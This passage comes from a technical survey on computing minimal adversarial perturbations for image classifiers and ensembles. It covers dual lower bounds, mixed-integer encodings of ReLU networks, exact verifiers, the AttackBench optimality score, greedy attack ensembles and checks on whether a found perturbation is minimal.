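For an ensemble, the solver can minimise ½Σ max(0, h_i(r))² within the ball. This works like the reverse hinge loss and also needs slightly larger gaps in practice.

If the members are linear, this function is convex and smooth, and a failed run also provides a proof. At a minimiser with a positive value, use the remaining shortfalls as the dual weights, λ_i = max(0, h_i(r)). The lower bound from the dual problem is then

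bᵀλ/‖Aᵀλ‖q = ε + Σλ_i²/‖Aᵀλ‖q,

which is greater than ε. If Aᵀλ is zero, the weights prove instead that no perturbation of any size works. In the two-feature example at p = 2, a budget of 3 leads to (2.846, 0.949), with shortfalls of 0.154 and 0.051. Using them as weights gives a lower bound of 3.162, which is the exact minimum, √10. The next run can therefore start from this bound instead of from ε, which shortens the search.

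For neural networks, a failed run doesn't prove that no successful perturbation exists within the budget, because the solver may have missed one. Such a miss moves the lower end of the interval above the true minimum, so later runs try only larger budgets. Repeating failed budgets from new starting points reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

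## How close to the true minimum do these methods come?

Every attack on a network gives only an upper bound on the minimum. For linear members, the dual problem gives a matching lower bound. For a network, proving that no smaller perturbation works is NP-hard in general, so we know the network's true minimum only where an exact method has finished.

### One neuron as an integer programme

A ReLU neuron computes a number v, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It outputs v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose v = 2u_1 − 3u_2 + 1, where u_1 and u_2 are pixel values between 0 and 1, so that v lies between −2 and 3. The encoding writes v as the output P minus a remainder N, and adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

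v = P − N, 0 ≤ P ≤ 3(1 − z), 0 ≤ N ≤ 2z.

If z = 0, then N = 0 and the output is v, which is possible only when v ≥ 0. If z = 1, the output is 0 and v = −N. Everything is linear except the requirement that z be a whole number. In later layers, the bounds that replace 3 and 2 come from passing the range of possible values forward through the network. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses a language model to search for faster formulations of integer programmes, describes this as the standard way to set these bounds.

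A verifier based on this encoding usually checks whether any input in a given set breaks a rule. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) explains how to make it find the minimal perturbation instead, by dropping the restriction on the input and minimising its distance from the original.

For example, let the neuron above be the whole network, let the input be (0.2, 0.6), and suppose that the network errs when P ≥ 0.6. At this input, v is −0.4, so the output and its gradient are both 0, and an attack that follows gradients has no direction to follow. The integer programme has two cases. With z = 1, the output stays at 0, so no perturbation works. With z = 0, the condition becomes 2r_1 − 3r_2 ≥ 1, and the single-constraint formula gives exact minima of 0.333 for ℓ1, 0.277 for ℓ2 and 0.2 for ℓ∞.

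With n neurons there can be 2^n cases, so solvers use the same branching as for majority votes. In the example, the first lower bound allows fractional values of z. It is zero because z = 0.68 permits an output of 0.96 at the unperturbed input. If an attack has already found an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.25, the solver can ignore larger ones, which shrinks the range of v to between −1.55 and 0.85 and raises the lower bound to 0.109 before any branching. If the range of v doesn't include zero, the neuron needs no binary variable.

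### What each norm requires

The constraints for the network don't involve p. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the auxiliary variables used for linear members make the objective linear, and under ℓ2 it is quadratic. For any other p, one can add the power cones from the linear case, one for each pixel, which gives a mixed-integer conic programme. Each subproblem in the branching is still convex, so its dual still gives valid lower bounds, but each of the possibly thousands of subproblems takes longer to solve.

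Other exact methods are less flexible. Reluplex, an early verifier, splits neurons into cases only when necessary. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that it handles ℓ∞ directly and ℓ1 through an extension, but doesn't easily generalise to other norms. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the identity behind the ℓ1 extension, |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. Using this identity adds one ReLU per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image, and each one slows the verifier. An integer programme needs only two linear inequalities per pixel, because minimising the sum pushes each auxiliary variable down to |x|.

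### How large the networks can be

The 2017 work with Reluplex searched for the smallest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, starting from perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. A year later, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* still gave a time of a few hours per input for a network with 300 hidden neurons.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found minimal perturbations two to three orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier verifier, mostly by tightening the bounds on each neuron before the search. For one MNIST classifier, they proved that 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and that the rest had none. The difficulty depends more on how many neurons could be on either side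 of zero than on the total number of neurons. Croce and Hein consider the computation prohibitive for large, normally trained networks.

Rambau and Richter (2025), in *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, solved the joint problem exactly for six networks. They know of no earlier exact method for several networks. Their networks classify 28 × 28 images of clothing and are tiny, with three hidden layers of eight neurons. They minimized the ℓ1 norm of a perturbation that had to give every network the same chosen wrong label, with an output at least 20% above that of any other class. They solved this for one image from each of the ten classes, using the free solver SCIP.

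| Networks to fool | Increase in the minimum over one network | Time per image | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 3–16 s | 146–1,368 |
| Six near-copies with slightly altered weights | at most 0.02% | 179–1,531 s | 11,654–118,516 |
| Six, five of them retrained from scratch | 19–135% | 313–30,949 s | 16,343–925,595 |

For the near-copies, the answer hardly changes, but the search still takes minutes because the programme has six times as many binary variables. The best direction also differs between separately trained networks, and the slowest image took more than eight hours, but in the median case the joint minimum was only 1.4 times the minimum for the first network.

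These values are exact for one target label and one margin. Finding the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong labels would require going through the other combinations too. Rambau and Richter didn't run attacks on the same problems, so we can't yet use their minima to measure how far the methods for sets of networks are from optimal.

### Upper bounds against lower bounds

When an exact method is too slow, solving the relaxed programme without branching still gives a lower bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed such bounds for the ℓ∞ norm by binary search on the perturbation budget, and compared them with upper bounds from projected gradient descent. On MNIST, the upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks with normal or adversarial training. The ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained to make this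 kind of proof easier. The comparison used only ten images because the tightest relaxation is slow to solve.

If the attack finds a perturbation of size 0.10 and the lower bound is 0.02, the true minimum can be anywhere between them. The ratio is 5, but the attack's result isn't necessarily 5 times too large, because the relaxation may cause most of the gap. In the example with one neuron, the lower bound was 0.109 when the true minimum was 0.2.

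Exact results show that attacks miss some perturbations. Tjeng and colleagues found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did for every training method and architecture they considered. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the much cruder straight-line attack described earlier produced perturbations that were on average 18% larger than the exact ℓ2 minimum.

### AttackBench: comparing attacks with the best of all attacks

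Researchers lack exact minima for large networks, but they can compare attacks with each other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The smallest perturbation that any attack found for an image serves as the estimate of the true minimum for that image.

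Their optimality score compares areas under the curves of robust accuracy against budget. Let s_k be the size that the attack finds for image k, s*_k the smallest size that any attack finds, and ε_0 the largest of the s*_k. Over the images that the model originally classifies correctly, the score works out as

Σ max(ε_0 − s_k, 0) / Σ (ε_0 − s*_k).

The score is 1 if the attack matches the best result on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε_0. Cinà and colleagues rank the attacks by their average score over models. These are the top two for each norm on CIFAR-10, where ℓ0 is the number of changed entries.

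| Norm | First | Score | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | APGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, aimed at several classes in turn | 97.6% | APGD | 97.5% |

APGD does well although it was designed for a fixed budget. To test it, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. No attack reached 100% for any norm, so each one missed at least one smaller perturbation that another attack found.

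An attack can score 97% even when its perturbations are all 20% larger than the best. Suppose the best sizes for three images are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and an attack's results are all 20% too large. Its score is 1.2/1.5 = 80%. If the third image needs 6 instead of 1.5, the same 20% error gives 10.2/10.5 = 97%. One very robust image can therefore give every attack a high score. The estimated optimum is also only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a perturbation that all the attacks miss has no effect on the scores.

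The same attack can give very different results in different software. APGD's ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code and about 26% in another library, which made five random starts by default and used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1%, while a reimplementation with a different default loss scored 97%.

### Why combining attacks can only help

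If several attacks find perturbations for the same image, the true minimum is no larger than the smallest one found, and adding another attack can't loosen this bound. For an ensemble, this holds as long as each perturbation fools every member. The attacks can also minimize a different norm. For example, the ℓ1.5 minimum is no larger than the ℓ1.5 norm of any perturbation found by an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack.

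Scionis and colleagues turned this into a method for building attack ensembles with a limited number of passes. Their pool of seven solvers covers ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and includes ALMA, FMN and a version of APGD that adjusts its own budget. Most solvers can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per added pass, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

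The ensembles were chosen on 17 robust models and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. The table gives the average optimality scores on those 13 models, measured against the best result from the whole pool.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and interpolated. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy.

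AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks, so this comparison doesn't show how much an ensemble gains over the best single attack. AttackBench's results allow a rough estimate. Its attacks together score 100% by definition, so on CIFAR-10 running all of them gains 1.6 points over the best single attack for ℓ0, 6.8 for ℓ1, 7.1 for ℓ2 and 2.4 for ℓ∞, but takes many times as much computation.

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to reject a new defence early. If its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, they conclude that the new defence is less robust at every perturbation size, because more passes can only lower its curve. But the older curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new one. The rule is sound for deciding which model would rank higher under their ensemble, but it is weaker evidence about the true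 minima.

### Several networks and other values of p

Both benchmarks attack one model at a time and use only ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Rambau and Richter give exact values for attacks on several networks at once, but these cover ten images under ℓ1. For p = 1.5 and p = 8, the evidence described earlier consists of two consistency checks by Liang and colleagues. These compare a solver with itself and provide neither exact minima nor lower bounds.

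Results for the standard norms do put some limits on the minimum for other norms. Since the minimum never increases with p, a certified lower bound for ℓ2 is also a lower bound for ℓ1.5, and one for ℓ∞ is also a lower bound for ℓ8. The ℓ1.5 norm of a vector with d entries is at most d^(1/6) times its ℓ2 norm, and its ℓ8 norm is at most d^(1/8) times its ℓ∞ norm. For a 32 × 32 colour image, these factors are 3.8 and 2.7. The ℓ1.5 minimum for such an image is therefore between 1 and 3.8 times the exact ℓ2 minimum, a range about as wide as the gaps between attacks and certified bounds on MNIST.

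### Checking a solution in practice

The first check is whether the perturbation meets the constraints. This involves clipping the perturbed input to the pixel range, running every member on the result, and recomputing the norm instead of relying on the solver's report. Liang and colleagues tested attacks that measured the distance between images by comparing the features they produce inside a network. One attack, Fast-LPA, exceeded its distance limit on 73.8% of the images when it used the cross-entropy loss.

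Next, one can shrink the perturbation by 1% and test it again. If the smaller version still fools every member, the original wasn't minimal. A perturbation can pass this test and still be far from minimal. In the earlier example where DeepFool stopped at (3, 0), any shorter step in the same direction fails, but the true minimum is 40% smaller. A stationarity test like PyGRANSO's would have detected this.

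A stationary point may be only a local minimum, and more starting points help to find better minima. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, raising FAB's restarts from 10 to 100 lowered average robust accuracy from 33.3% to 29.5% under ℓ1, but only from 46.2% to 45.5% under ℓ∞. Even with 100 restarts, FAB left accuracy 17 points higher than the best attack did for one model at one ℓ∞ threshold.

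Iteration limits also need attention because the defaults often stopped APGD and FAB too early. Liang and colleagues warn that even their higher limits may have been too low, and the number of iterations needed varies from image to image. It is safer to track the size of the smallest perturbation found so far and continue while it is still falling.

Finally, one can change the solver or the loss. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, PyGRANSO lowered accuracy to 88.7% with cross-entropy and to 68.2% with the margin loss. APGD lowered it to 67.3% with the two losses combined, and adding PyGRANSO's results lowered it by less than 0.1 points more. This agreement is reassuring, but both solvers follow gradients and can miss the same perturbation, as with the neuron whose gradient was zero. One can measure the attack's error more directly by running it on a few linear members or a very small ReLU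 network, where the exact minimum is available.
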